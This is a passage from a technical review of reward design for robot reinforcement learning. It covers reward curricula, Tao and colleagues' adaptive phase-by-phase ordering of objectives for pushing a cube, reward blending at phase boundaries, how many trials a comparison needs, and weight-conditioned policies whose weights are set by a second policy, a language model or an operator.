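Freitag and colleagues explain that this mostly happened where the task reward was low and robots trained the ordinary way exploited the auxiliary terms without learning the task. On the base reward or success rate, the curriculum did at least as well as ordinary training in every case except the easier turning task. But the full reward is supposed to express what the designer wants. If a robot that ignores the task scores higher than one that attempts it, either the second robot still performs the task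 too poorly to offset its penalties or the reward is wrong.

Training a robot both with and without the curriculum is therefore a useful check. In the finger-spinning task, SAC's average full reward was 0.44 with ordinary training and 0.83 with the curriculum, so ordinary training had missed a better policy. If a robot scores higher with ordinary training but doesn't do the task, the designer should examine the reward before trying another schedule.

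Freitag and colleagues let each auxiliary term in the mobile robot's reward range from −1 to 1, because a robot that only loses points could learn to crash early and end the episode. But a robot that drives well then earns more the longer it drives. At w = 0.5, the auxiliary terms can add as much as 0.75 points per step, while reaching the goal earns 10 points once. When the researchers also multiplied the goal reward by 1 − w, it fell to 5 points, which perfect driving can earn in seven steps. The SAC version of the curriculum then failed to learn the task. The researchers fixed this by keeping the goal reward at its full value throughout training.

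### Raising and lowering a collision penalty

An earlier version of the idea let a penalty fall as well as rise. Kawakami, Ishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Learning 6DoF Grasping Using Reward-Consistent Demonstration*, trained a robot arm with a two-finger gripper to grasp a cup. They gave high-priority conditions large rewards at first, then raised the rewards for low-priority conditions once the robot met the high-priority ones. "Priority" here mainly means the order in which the robot learns the conditions.

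The researchers divided the grasp into turning the hand towards the cup, approaching it and closing the fingers. During the approach, the robot had to avoid hitting the cup. If it still hadn't succeeded after a certain number of steps, the researchers reduced the collision penalty, because the robot might have learned to avoid the cup altogether. When the approach succeeded, they increased the penalty again. Once the success rate was high enough, they added a small penalty per step to make the robot faster.

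The finished policy took about 80 steps per grasp, compared with at least 200 in the human demonstrations. A robot trained by reinforcement learning on the undivided task got stuck and never learned to close its hand at the cup. But that robot also had no demonstrations, so the comparison can't show how much the changing penalties contributed.

### When a curriculum makes no difference

Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found almost no benefit from a reward curriculum. (Haghir Chehreghani also co-developed the two-stage method.) Their simulated truck first learned to avoid accidents and save driver time. The researchers then added the cost of energy to the reward, and finally the revenue for reaching the destination. When they added the energy cost, the success rate fell from 44.80% to 10.35% and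 the average speed from 11.4 to 3.8 metres per second. After the final stage, the success rate was 7.15%, compared with 2.50% without a curriculum.

Their figures suggest why the truck slowed down. At a discount factor of 0.99, a common default, driving to the destination at their ideal speed costs about 1.47 euros in driver time and energy, while standing still until the episode ends costs about 1.38 euros. Driving cost only 0.88 euros before the researchers added the energy cost. The middle stage therefore seems to have taught the truck to stop, because its reward penalized energy use but included no payment for arriving. Following Lee's advice to keep the final objective visible throughout training would have ruled out this order of stages.

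Pathare and colleagues then divided the driver and energy costs by the distance travelled in each step. This raised success to 73.50% with the curriculum and 73.25% without it. Better scaling made the reward easy enough to learn from directly, so the order no longer mattered. This is a good reason to check how the terms are scaled before building a schedule, although the study didn't test learning the task first, since its curriculum added the reward for completing the task last.

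Varied starting states can also make a curriculum unnecessary. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* used fixed penalties from the start of training and found that moderate changes in their weights hardly affected performance, while the variety of starting states mattered much more. If some episodes start with a part already halfway into its hole, even a clumsy push can complete the insertion, and the robot soon learns that moving is worthwhile.

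### One ranking for the whole task

A curriculum of this kind works best when the desired behaviour is a refinement of what the robot learned in the first stage, as smoother movement usually is. Avoiding a collision may require a different behaviour. If an arm has learned to carry parts straight through the space where a cable hangs, it needs a new route, and small improvements to the old one may never lead to it. The first stage also lets the robot move roughly and hit things, which is harmless in simulation but can damage equipment on a real bench. Freitag and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

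More importantly for tasks with phases, the same weights apply throughout every episode once w has reached its target. The assembly robot's contact penalty would still be as large at the hole as on the way there, however gradually the designer had introduced it. A designer who wants the ranking to change within an episode can write phase-dependent terms and introduce them through the curriculum, or use a curriculum that itself differs by phase, as Tao and colleagues do.

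## Letting the robot find its own order of objectives: the table-pushing experiment

A designer who wants a robot to learn objectives in a different order in each phase would normally have to choose every order by hand. In the adaptive hierarchical curriculum, a method from Tao and colleagues, the robot instead ranks the objectives in each phase by how much reward it has been collecting for each, then learns them one after another. The researchers compared this method with four simpler ways of training a robot arm to push a cube off a table.

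### The task and its reward terms

A cube with 20 cm sides stands in the middle of a table, surrounded by obstacles. A JACO arm with a roughly cylindrical tool has to push the cube over the edge without touching the obstacles. Every 0.05 seconds, the policy turns each of five joints by 0.01 radians in either direction or leaves it still. An episode lasts up to 60 seconds, or 1,200 steps.

The tool's position determines the phase. The tool is outside the obstacles' boundary in the approach phase, among the obstacles or up to 5 cm above their tops in the pre-manipulation phase, and within a region with 25 cm sides around the cube in the manipulation phase. The policy doesn't receive the phase as an input, but it observes the joint angles, which determine where the tool is.

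Each of the three reward terms pays either 1 or −1 at every step:

- The obstacle term pays −1 if any obstacle is moving and 1 otherwise.
- The manipulation term pays 1 if d − l has grown since the last step and −1 otherwise. Here d is the cube's distance from its starting point and l is the tool's distance from the cube, so the robot gains by approaching the cube and by pushing it away.
- The time term pays −1 if the tool has slowed down since the last step and 1 otherwise, which isn't the same as paying for an early finish.

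Tao and colleagues gave all three terms the same two values because the method compares their totals. Otherwise, a term that could give 100 points would rank first simply because of its scale.

### How the method sets the order

The robot first trains on the plain sum of the three terms. Once it has visited a phase 50 times, it ranks the objectives for that phase. For each objective, it totals the reward within each visit, averages the 50 totals and takes the absolute value. The objective with the largest result comes first.

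Suppose each visit lasts 100 steps. If the obstacle term is 1 at every step, its average total is 100. If the time term is 1 at 20 steps and −1 at 80, its total is −60, which counts as 60. If the manipulation term is 1 at 55 steps and −1 at 45, its total is 10. The order is then obstacles, time, manipulation.

The robot learns the objectives through three reward levels. If f₁ is now the term ranked first in this phase, f₂ the second and f₃ the third, the levels are

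R₁ = f₁

R₂ = f₁ + f₂

R₃ = f₁ + f₂ + f₃

The robot moves to the next level when the variance of its episode rewards over the last ten episodes falls below a threshold. Its reward for the level it has just finished then becomes a constraint. If an episode's total for that level falls below the average of the last ten episodes, the algorithm ends the episode, discards its data, and updates the policy with randomly chosen older data instead.

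Tao and colleagues report when each step happened in a training run of 300 episodes:

| Phase | Order set after | First objective learned after | Second objective learned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 50 episodes | 62 episodes | 113 episodes |
| Pre-manipulation | 142 episodes | 161 episodes | 194 episodes |
| Manipulation | 209 episodes | 223 episodes | 261 episodes |

The robot reached the later phases less often at first, so it took longer to complete 50 visits. In the manipulation phase, it trained on all three terms together for only the last 39 episodes.

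### Results for the five methods

Tao and colleagues compared the adaptive order with an order they set by hand for each phase, the same hand-set order without blending at the phase boundaries, one fixed order for all phases, and an equally weighted sum with no order at all. They trained each method five times and tested the best policies in 40 trials:

| Method | Successes | Obstacle contacts | Contacts by phase | Average time |
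|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive order | 37 (92.5%) | 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 3.8 s |
| Hand-set by phase | 34 (85%) | 5 | 0, 4, 1 | 4.4 s |
| Hand-set, no blending | 31 (77.5%) | 9 | 0, 7, 2 | 4.7 s |
| Fixed order | 30 (75%) | 36 | 0, 5, 31 | 6.5 s |
| Equal sum | 4 (10%) | 39 | not reported | 8.3 s |

The times almost certainly come from simulation. The researchers also ran the trained policy on the physical arm, but they lengthened each step to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, 3.8 seconds would allow fewer than eight steps and turn each joint by less than 5 degrees. They give no separate success rate for the physical arm.

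The fixed-order robot was the fastest of the four staged methods in the approach phase, at 0.7 seconds, but 31 of its 36 contacts happened in the manipulation phase. The left side of the cube had fewer obstacles, so this robot approached from the left and pushed the cube to the right. The adaptive robot went round to the more crowded right side and pushed to the left, where it was less likely to hit anything. The choice of push direction might therefore explain most of the difference in contacts.

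Tao and colleagues say that each method produced the same kind of behaviour each time they repeated the training, which makes it less likely that this choice was an accident of early exploration. They conclude that one fixed order can't describe the priorities in every phase, and that changing the order by phase improves both learning and the finished policy.

In the preprint, Tao and colleagues describe the experiment differently than in the journal. They set the priorities every 30 episodes, and the network has 1,000 neurons per layer instead of 100. The third reward term compares the time spent in a phase with the length of that phase in the previous episode. They leave out the hand-set method without blending, but the results for the other four methods are identical to those in the journal, except that the cube's average travel under the equal sum is 0.53 m in the preprint and 0.24 m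 in the journal. The shorter distance makes more sense for a robot that usually failed. Because the other results match, both versions probably report the same trials, so at least one description of the training must be wrong.

### The last reward is the same for every method

At the third level, the reward is f₁ + f₂ + f₃, whatever the order of the terms. Apart from the blending at the boundaries, the adaptive method therefore ends with the same reward in every phase. The equal-sum robot had this reward from the start, and the hand-set and fixed orders also lead to it if training lasts long enough.

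The finished reward therefore doesn't make obstacle avoidance more important in one phase than in another. The methods differ in the learning order and in the rule for ending episodes, so any real difference in the results must come from these. As with the two-stage curriculum of Freitag and colleagues, an easier start can help a robot find a better policy under a reward that was available from the beginning.

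The results by phase support this. In the manipulation phase, the fixed-order robot had an average normalised reward of 0.37, compared with 0.62 for the adaptive robot. If both figures measure the same sum, the fixed-order robot missed a better policy, so this counts as a failed search rather than a wrong reward under the test described earlier.

Replacing the equal sum with a fixed order, which does not depend on the phase, produced the largest increase in success, from 10% to 75%. Most of the gain in success therefore came from learning the objectives one at a time under the termination rule. But the fixed-order robot touched obstacles almost as often as the equal-sum robot. Contacts became rare only with the two hand-set methods and the adaptive one, so an order that depends on the phase seems to have helped mainly with avoiding obstacles.

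The equal-sum robot might also have needed more practice. Training lasted 300 episodes of up to 1,200 steps each, or at most 360,000 steps, and a robot that learns slowly could catch up later. The experiment can't show whether the adaptive method leads to a better final policy or only speeds up learning.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the learning order from that of the termination rule, because all the staged methods used both. Training with the adaptive order but without ending episodes early would show how much the order contributes. Training with random orders and the termination rule would show whether it matters which objective comes first. Three objectives can be ordered six ways in each phase, which gives 216 combinations over the three phases, and the experiment covered three of them.

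### What the ranking rule measures

Tao and colleagues rank an objective highly when its average reward is large, whether positive or negative. An objective the robot always achieves therefore ranks as high as one it always fails. An objective it achieves half the time ranks last because the positive and negative rewards cancel.

In the approach phase, the robot could not reach an obstacle, so the obstacle term gave a reward of 1 at every step and ranked first. The designer of an assembly task might also want obstacle avoidance ranked first, but for an unrelated reason. In the pre-manipulation phase, where the robot could hit obstacles, the time term ranked first. Tao and colleagues suggest that the robot was slow to adjust its pose there and so collected a large time penalty.

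The rule may also be a poor measure of how easy an objective is to learn. An objective with a constant reward needs no learning, while one with a constant penalty could be very hard. The preprint's explanation is that a larger total gives the robot more information, but if every action in a phase earns the same reward, the robot can't tell which action is better. There may have been nothing to learn for the obstacle term in the approach phase, which passed the test for being learned after only 12 episodes, close to the minimum for a test that looks at ten.

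The test can mistake a stuck robot for one that has mastered an objective, because rewards vary little in both cases. Freitag and colleagues guarded against this by requiring the reward to exceed what a random policy earned, while Tao and colleagues checked only the variance.

They propose trying the opposite rules in future work, such as starting with the objective that has earned the least. A more direct measure of progress would be how much the robot's score on an objective has improved over the last few dozen episodes. The robot would then spend its time on objectives it is learning and skip any it has mastered or can't yet improve.

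None of these rules shows how much an objective matters to the designer, who still has to express that with a weight or a limit.

### Ending an episode when a learned objective slips

Tao and colleagues call the termination rule a hard priority constraint, but it protects the top objective less than the name suggests. At the third level, the constraint applies to R₂, the sum of the first two terms, so the robot still satisfies it after losing 20 points on the first objective and gaining 20 on the second. The strict orders described earlier would not allow this trade-off.

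The threshold also has no tolerance. Even after a policy has stopped changing, its reward will vary slightly between episodes, and if the variation is roughly symmetrical, about half of the episodes will fall below the average. If followed literally, the rule would discard those episodes even though the robot had forgotten nothing. Adding a tolerance like those used for strict orders would avoid this.

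Discarding the bad episodes also removes the robot's evidence of which actions damaged a learned objective. A critic trained only on the episodes that went well will overestimate the return from risky actions. Replacing the discarded episodes with older data doesn't suit PPO, which normally learns from the current policy's experience.

*CaT* (2024), on legged robots, explains that ending future rewards at every violation can be too cautious and hinder exploration, and that a robot that has entered a forbidden region learns nothing about how to get out. *CaT* instead cuts off future rewards with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. The simulation continues, and the robot has an incentive to reduce a large violation to a small one.

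This graded rule can cause problems in a task with phases. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft with two arms to approach a tumbling object, hold it between two flat discs and stop its rotation. They point out that CaT scales each violation by the largest one seen in the whole task. Suppose a position error exceeds its limit by up to 50 cm during the approach but by only 1 cm during the capture. The capture error then gets 1/50 of the maximum probability, although a centimetre may be enough to make the grasp fail.

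Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve this by splitting such a constraint into a loose limit that applies throughout and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. When they used a single constraint instead, it failed as they had predicted. Tao and colleagues avoid this problem because they set separate thresholds for each phase.

### Blending rewards at a phase boundary

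When the tool crosses from one phase into the next, the order of the objectives changes, and so can the reward. Tao and colleagues wanted to make this change gradual so that it wouldn't disturb learning. If x is the distance from the boundary, their printed formula is

R = ½ tanh(αx) R_old + ½ tanh(αx) R_new, if x ≤ δ

R = R_new, if x > δ

The experiment uses α = 1 and δ = 0.05, presumably in metres. Both rewards are multiplied by the same factor, which is 0 at the boundary and 0.025 at 5 cm away. The formula therefore removes nearly all reward near the boundary and then restores it all at once, rather than replacing one reward with the other. At the third level, a step on which every term equals 1 gives 0 points at the boundary, 0.15 points at 5 cm and 3 points just beyond 5 cm. The penalties shrink in the same way, so hitting an obstacle in this zone barely lowers the reward.

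The effect would be worst in the manipulation phase. The region around the cube extends only 2.5 cm beyond each face, so a tool that has just touched the cube is at most 2.5 cm inside the boundary. The robot would start pushing with at most 2.5% of its normal reward. Since the robot learned to push, the code probably differed from the formula.

The preprint's formula has a minus sign in front of the second ½, which gives half the difference between the two rewards, multiplied by tanh(αx). At the third level the two rewards are equal, so the robot would receive zero reward everywhere within 5 cm of the boundary.

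In a proper crossfade, the two weights always add up to 1:

R = (1 − w) R_old + w R_new

w = ½ (1 + tanh(αx))

Here x has to be negative before the boundary and positive after it. With α = 1, the weight on the new reward would rise only from 0.475 to 0.525 between 5 cm before the boundary and 5 cm after it, so the curve has to be steeper. With α = 60, the weights compare with the printed ones as follows:

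| Distance past the boundary | Printed: old, new | Crossfade: old, new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.012, 0.012 | 0.047, 0.953 |
| 5 cm | 0.025, 0.025 | 0.002, 0.998 |
| just over 5 cm | 0, 1 | 0.002, 0.998 |

A correct crossfade would have no effect at the third level, where the old and new rewards are the same. It matters more at the first level, where the adaptive robot began with only the obstacle term in the approach phase and only the time term in the pre-manipulation phase. These two rewards had nothing in common, so a sudden switch between them is riskier than in Freitag and colleagues' curriculum, where the old reward is part of the new one.

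The hand-set method did slightly better with blending (34 successes and five contacts) than without it (31 successes and nine contacts), but chance could easily explain a difference of three successes. The printed formula is probably not the one the robot trained on, so a designer can't copy the method from it.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test of blending in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Stage Incentive Mechanism of Dense Reward*, training a simulated six-joint arm to reach targets at random positions. A "posture" reward penalised movement in the wrong direction when the arm was far from the target, and a "stride" reward penalised fast joint movement when it was close. Both also included the same reward for getting close to the target.

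One version switched from posture to stride at a distance of 0.5. The other used the distance D, capped at 1, as the weight:

R = (1 − D) R_stride + D R_posture

At a distance of 0.3, the reward is 70% stride and 30% posture. The reward for getting close keeps its full weight at every distance because it appears in both parts and their weights add up to 1. Only the weights of the two penalties change with distance.

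Peng and colleagues tested each version in 500 trials with two learning algorithms. With SAC, success rose from 93.2% with the sudden switch to 97.0% with the blend. With DDPG, another off-policy algorithm, it rose from 93.8% to 99.6%. The blend also reduced the number of episodes needed for training to converge by about a third with SAC and a quarter with DDPG. The gains in success rate are probably too large to come from chance variation between trials, but they could still come from differences between training runs.

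Smoothness may not be the only reason for the improvement. The blended reward changes over the whole distance from 1 to 0, so it also differs from the switching reward far from the switch point. At a distance of 0.2, for example, the direction penalty still has a weight of 0.2 in the blended reward but none in the switching reward. A test of smoothness alone would blend only in a narrow band around 0.5.

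Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use a crossfade of this kind for their spacecraft. A smooth function of the distance to the target sets the weight on following one of the target's faces with the arms, and the rest of the weight goes to keeping the arms still. Under a second function, based on contact, the robot can earn the reward for stopping the rotation only once the grasp is good. This difference between phases stays in the finished reward, unlike the ranking in Tao's method.

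They also multiply the arm's commands by the distance function, so the arms can hardly move until the spacecraft is close. Without this, the spacecraft could grab the target early and pull it in instead of flying up to it. In their tests, the grasp became unreliable only when they removed the function from both the reward and the commands. The full method succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. They also report that the robot learned neither behaviour properly when they simply added up the rewards for the separate phases.

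### How many trials a comparison needs

With 40 trials per policy, chance can produce large differences. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the data reasonably well. The interval is about 80% to 97% for the adaptive policy, which succeeded 37 times, and about 71% to 93% for the hand-set policy, which succeeded 34 times.

Fisher's exact test compares two success rates. It gives the probability, p, of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both policies were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

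| Adaptive order compared with | Successes | p |
|---|---|---|
| hand-set by phase | 37 and 34 | 0.48 |
| hand-set, no blending | 37 and 31 | 0.11 |
| fixed order | 37 and 30 | 0.07 |
| equal sum | 37 and 4 | below 0.0001 |

Only the difference from the equal sum is clear. The experiment gives no good evidence that letting the robot choose the order leads to more successes than setting the order by hand, or even than using one fixed order.

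The difference in contacts looks more convincing, with 2 for the adaptive order and 36 for the fixed one, but one bad trial can contain several contacts. Tao and colleagues don't make clear whether a trial with a contact can count as a success. If it can't, all 36 contacts happened in the fixed-order robot's ten failed trials, so they add less to the comparison of success rates than they seem to.

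The adaptive policy took 3.8 ± 0.3 seconds and the hand-set policy took 4.4 ± 0.6 seconds, a saving of about 14%. The difference is statistically clear if these ranges are standard deviations across trials. Tao and colleagues give a much larger saving of 36.4% in their summary because they compared the adaptive policy with the average of the other four methods, which is just under 6 seconds. This average includes the equal sum, which took 8.3 seconds and almost always failed.

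If the true success rates were 92.5% and 85%, an experiment would need about 275 trials per method for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. According to *Physical AI* (2026), separating 60% from 70% at the same power takes about 356 trials per policy. More trials are needed there despite the larger gap because success rates near 50% vary more from sample to sample.

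Comparing two success rates takes more trials than measuring one. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, gives an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points for ten trials near a success rate of 50%, and about ±10 points for 100 trials. It recommends at least 100 trials per task to separate policies less than 10 points apart. Even that is often too few, because with 100 trials each, two policies with true rates of 60% and 70% would differ significantly in only about a third of experiments.

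Forty trials are still more than most studies of robot hands report. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 learning methods for multi-fingered hands. Among the real-robot results that included the number of trials per condition, the median was 15 and the most common number was 10. At 20 trials, even a 20-point difference is not significant.

Matched trials, in which both policies start from the same positions, can reduce the number of trials needed. The researcher compares the policies using only the starts where one succeeds and the other fails. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 points, assuming the policies have different outcomes on 30% of the starts. For the difference between 92.5% and 85%, the number depends on whether the policies fail from the same starts. If the hand-set policy fails from every start where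 the adaptive one fails, about 100 pairs are enough. If their failures are unrelated, the experiment needs about 280 pairs, which is no fewer than without matching.

A researcher can also stop early when the answer becomes obvious. But repeating an ordinary test after every trial and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test designed for repeated checking, in which the number of trials depends on how much the policies differ in performance.

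*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this approach to scores that measure partial success. For the cube, such a score could combine the distance it moved with the number of contacts. Abuelsamen cites an example from Snyder and colleagues in which establishing a difference takes 80 trials with pass-or-fail scores and 18 with a continuous score.

More trials would only show which of the two trained policies is better. Comparing the training methods requires running each several times, because a poor method can produce a good policy by luck. Tao and colleagues ran each method five times but give trial results only for the best policies. If they chose these policies by their results in the 40 trials, the reported success rates are probably too high. For example, if five policies each had a true success rate of 85%, the best result among them in 40 trials each would average about 91%.

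Reporting all five runs would make the same experiment more informative. If every adaptive policy had done better than every hand-set one, a test based only on their order would give p = 0.008. The extra trials would also be quick, since 275 attempts at about 4 seconds each take roughly 20 minutes of simulated time.

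## Letting a second policy, a language model or an operator change the weights

In the cube-pushing experiment, training permanently fixed the balance between objectives. A weight-conditioned policy instead takes the weights as an input and learns to act under many weightings, so its priorities can change between phases without retraining. Lu and colleagues used such policies to map the trade-offs available to a robot. To use one in a task with phases, a designer also has to decide who sets the weights while the robot works. A second policy or a human operator can do this. A language model has so far been used earlier, to adjust the reward weights during training.

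### Training one policy for many weightings

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated humanoid and a two-legged robot to imitate recorded human movements. The reward has seven objectives, such as matching the joint angles of the upper body, matching speeds and moving smoothly. Before each training episode, the algorithm draws seven random weights that add up to 1, gives them to both the policy and the critic, and keeps them fixed until the episode ends.

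The critic predicts a separate return for each objective. It needs the weights as an input because they change the robot's behaviour, and with it the return on every objective. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each objective and combines them:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₇A₇

Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 for speed and −3 for precision. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted total is 0.5, so the action becomes more likely, whereas equal weights give −0.5 and make it less likely. The policy can learn both responses because it can distinguish the two situations.

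This flexibility requires more training time. Alegre and colleagues needed about five days per character on one graphics card. A policy trained only on equal weights learned faster and earned somewhat more reward under those weights, although the researchers expect longer training to narrow the gap.

The training setup also has to allow for robots that are cautious on purpose. Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to carry loose boxes, stacked on a flat board on its back. Their policy takes two weights, one for moving as commanded and one for keeping the boxes in place. Simulators often move a robot to harder terrain when it has walked far enough, but a robot that puts the boxes first should walk slowly. They therefore scored progress as

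c = c_move^(w_move) × c_payload^(w_payload)

and made the terrain harder when c reached 0.8. If a robot scores 0.5 for movement and 0.95 for its payload, c is 0.84 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so the robot moves up a level. With equal weights, c is 0.69, and the robot stays where it is.

### Switching the weights between phases

Changing the weights partway through a task can produce behaviour that no fixed set of weights can. In the invented assembly task with the 2-second slow approach, no fixed ratio produced both a fast approach and a slow insertion. An operator can get both by setting the ratio to 5 for the approach (above the threshold of 4) and 2 for the insertion (below the threshold of 2.67).

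But switching weights can fail in the same way as switching rankings if the policy learned with weights that never changed during an episode. Suppose a finished assembly earns 10 points and the contact it requires carries a penalty of 8. If the weights during the approach are 0.2 for assembly and 0.8 for contact, inserting the part is worth 2 − 6.4 = −4.4, while staying away is worth 0. The robot therefore never reaches the hole, where the weights would switch to 0.8 and 0.2 and make insertion worth 8 − 1.6 = 6.4.

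The designer can again give contact its own objective in each phase, or change the weights within training episodes too. The problem matters less for walking, where a robot earns most of its reward continuously, than for assembly, where the decisive contact comes last. The four weight-conditioned policies discussed here all control walking robots or simulated characters, and they learned with weights that stayed fixed within each episode.

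### A second policy that chooses the weights

Alegre and colleagues froze their trained policy and put a second one above it. At each control step, this high-level policy observes the character and the movement to imitate, then outputs seven weights. It learns from a different reward than the first policy. A network called a discriminator tries to tell simulated movements from recorded ones, and the high-level policy earns

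r = −log(1 − D)

where D is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the movement is a real recording. An estimate of 0.5 earns 0.69 points and one of 0.9 earns 2.30.

The chosen weights changed with the movement. For example, the weight on velocity rose briefly at the start of a spin, and the weights on joint tracking rose during two high punches. Across 80,000 simulated episodes, the average joint error was 9.55 degrees, about 5% lower than the 10.02 degrees with equal weights. But equal weights are an easy baseline, and a better set of fixed weights might have done as well, so the test doesn't show that the weights had to vary.

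The two levels did help with learning. When Alegre and colleagues trained the lower policy directly on the discriminator's reward, its behaviour collapsed to a narrow range of movements. Choosing seven weights for a character that can already move is easier than learning to move from the same reward.

Namura and colleagues designed their second policy, the weight adjuster, to change the weights gradually. It sees only the robot's own joint and motion sensors, not the boxes, and updates the weights every 0.08 seconds, or once every four control steps. Training also penalises each change by

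λ ‖w_t − w_{t−1}‖²

The penalty favours gradual changes. Raising the payload weight from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the movement weight from 0.5 to 0.1, so a single jump incurs a penalty of 0.32λ. Four equal steps incur a total of 0.08λ. The factor λ is larger when the robot is steady and smaller when its commands or posture change quickly, so the adjuster can still react to a sudden tilt.

During one climb over a 44% slope, the weight on the payload objective was about 0.95 while the robot stood still, 0.5–0.7 as it started to walk on flat ground, 0.8 on the way up and 0.9 on the way down. A designer might write similar changes for separate phases, but nobody had defined phases here.

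On the real robot, the adaptive method succeeded in 68 of 80 trials on slopes and steps with stacks of two and three boxes, compared with 54 of 80 for a policy trained on one fixed weighting. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for these totals. But the comparison covers only one trained policy of each kind, and the adaptive method's weight-conditioned policy had trained with twice as many simulated robots.

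In a more demanding comparison in simulation, Namura and colleagues ran the same weight-conditioned policy without the adjuster, then selected the fixed weights that had worked best for each combination of terrain and number of boxes. With those weights, the policy succeeded 73.8% of the time on average, compared with 69.9% with the adjuster and 67.1% for the policy trained on one weighting. The researchers also mention that the best single set of weights for all conditions was competitive overall. The adjuster therefore saves the designer a search for good weights, but the experiment doesn't show that changing weights during a run works better than choosing them well beforehand.

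### A language model that tunes the reward

Within this evidence, only the work with language models concerns manipulation. *SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robot arms on nine tasks, including stacking cubes, putting an object in a drawer and hanging up a cup. GPT-5.5, a language model, first divides each task into phases and writes the conditions for completing each one, such as "the gripper is aligned with the handle". A conventional controller tries out the resulting program. A robot then learns to imitate the controller's successful attempts, and reinforcement learning adds small corrections to its movements.

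The language model also sets the weights for these corrections. In each phase, every condition has a cost c_j that falls as the robot gets closer to meeting it. The robot's progress score is

S = 1 − (w₁c₁ + … + w_m c_m) / (w₁ + … + w_m)

and the robot earns progress points only when it beats its best score so far in that phase. The weights usually start near 1. After the imitating robot has attempted the task, the language model receives a report on each phase, including which conditions were still unmet when the robot ran out of time. It can then raise the weights on the conditions that are holding the robot back.

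The prompt includes an instruction to keep each new weight between half and twice its old value, and between 0.1 and 10 overall. S depends only on the ratios between weights, and the model can change a ratio fourfold within these limits by doubling one weight and halving another. Two conditions that each had half the influence would then have 80% and 20%.

The finished policy doesn't take these weights as an input, so nobody can adjust them while the robot works. The method automates reward tuning, with separate weights for each phase.

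The full system averaged 82.0% success across the nine tasks in its main run. None of the ablations isolates the weight tuning. When Wang and colleagues replaced the progress reward with occasional rewards, success fell to 35.7%, but this removed the conditions along with their weights. Measuring what the tuning adds would require a run that leaves every weight at 1 and keeps everything else the same.

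Another of their experiments suggests that the balance between conditions matters. Robots that learned from the program's reward without first imitating the controller never succeeded. They often satisfied the orientation conditions while moving away from the target position, then stopped exploring. One group of terms can therefore dominate the others even when each has an upper limit, but the experiment doesn't show that a language model can find the right balance.

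### An operator who sets the weights

An operator needs a small number of weights with understandable effects. *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) uses three for a Unitree Go2: tracking, for following speed commands; stability, for keeping the body level; and efficiency, for saving effort. The reward also contains terms for a workable gait, such as lifting the feet for long enough, but the operator can't change those. During training, every weight was at least 0.1, because a robot that isn't rewarded for following commands might never learn to walk.

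On the real robot, they compared equal weights with three settings that put 0.8 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others. These are the averages over five trials in which the robot received the same recorded commands every time:

| Highest weight | Energy per metre | Position error | Velocity error | Peak tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (equal) | 124.6 J | 0.534 m | 0.444 m/s | 0.196 rad |
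| efficiency | 102.3 J | 0.624 m | 0.444 m/s | 0.187 rad |
| stability | 132.4 J | 0.538 m | 0.428 m/s | 0.158 rad |
| tracking | 169.6 J | 0.405 m | 0.493 m/s | 0.281 rad |

Compared with equal weights, the efficiency setting reduced energy use by 18%, the tracking setting reduced position error by 24%, and the stability setting reduced peak tilt by 19%. Mousa and colleagues emphasise larger reductions of 30%, 39% and 59%, but those come from trials in which a person steered with a joystick, so the commands differed from run to run. They kept the weights fixed during every run they report, so their results show that an operator can choose a behaviour before the robot sets off, but they don't show whether the robot copes when the weights change on the way.

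Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, did test such a change, on a simulated Booster T1 humanoid. The robot has to balance following a speed command against giving way when someone pushes it. To make the two comparable, they convert a push F into the velocity kF that a fully compliant robot would adopt. The rewards for a robot moving at velocity v, when the command is v_c, are

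r_command = exp(−‖v − v_c‖² / σ)

r_force = exp(−‖v − kF‖² / σ)

In a 12-second run, the weights changed every 4 seconds, and the robot's response to being pushed changed with them. When the robot was told to walk forwards and was pushed from the side, it could partly satisfy both objectives by walking diagonally.

The width σ of these rewards affects whether changing the weights shifts the robot's velocity gradually or abruptly. Suppose σ is 0.25, the command is 1 m/s forwards and the push corresponds to 0.5 m/s backwards. With equal weights of 1, moving at the midpoint of 0.25 m/s earns only 0.21 points, while fully obeying either the command or the push earns about 1. The best velocity would therefore jump from one to the other as the weights pass equality. This happens when the two velocities differ by more than √(2σ), here 0.71 m/s. Leng and colleagues measured a smooth transition in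 their tests, so the jump isn't inevitable, but a designer who reuses these formulas should check the width.

The best example of an operator changing weights during a movement on a real robot is a double pirouette by Alegre and colleagues' two-legged robot. They gave velocity a high weight at the start so that the robot would build up enough rotation, and gave smoothness a higher weight at the end so that it would come out of the turn gently. Finding the weights took about a day of trials on the robot, while retraining to try even one new weighting would have taken five days.

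The operators in these experiments chose the weights for a known movement or for a whole run. An operator could hardly change the weights by hand at the instant an assembly robot's part meets the hole, so they would have to prepare a schedule that changes the weights at the phase boundaries.

### Whether behaviour follows the weights

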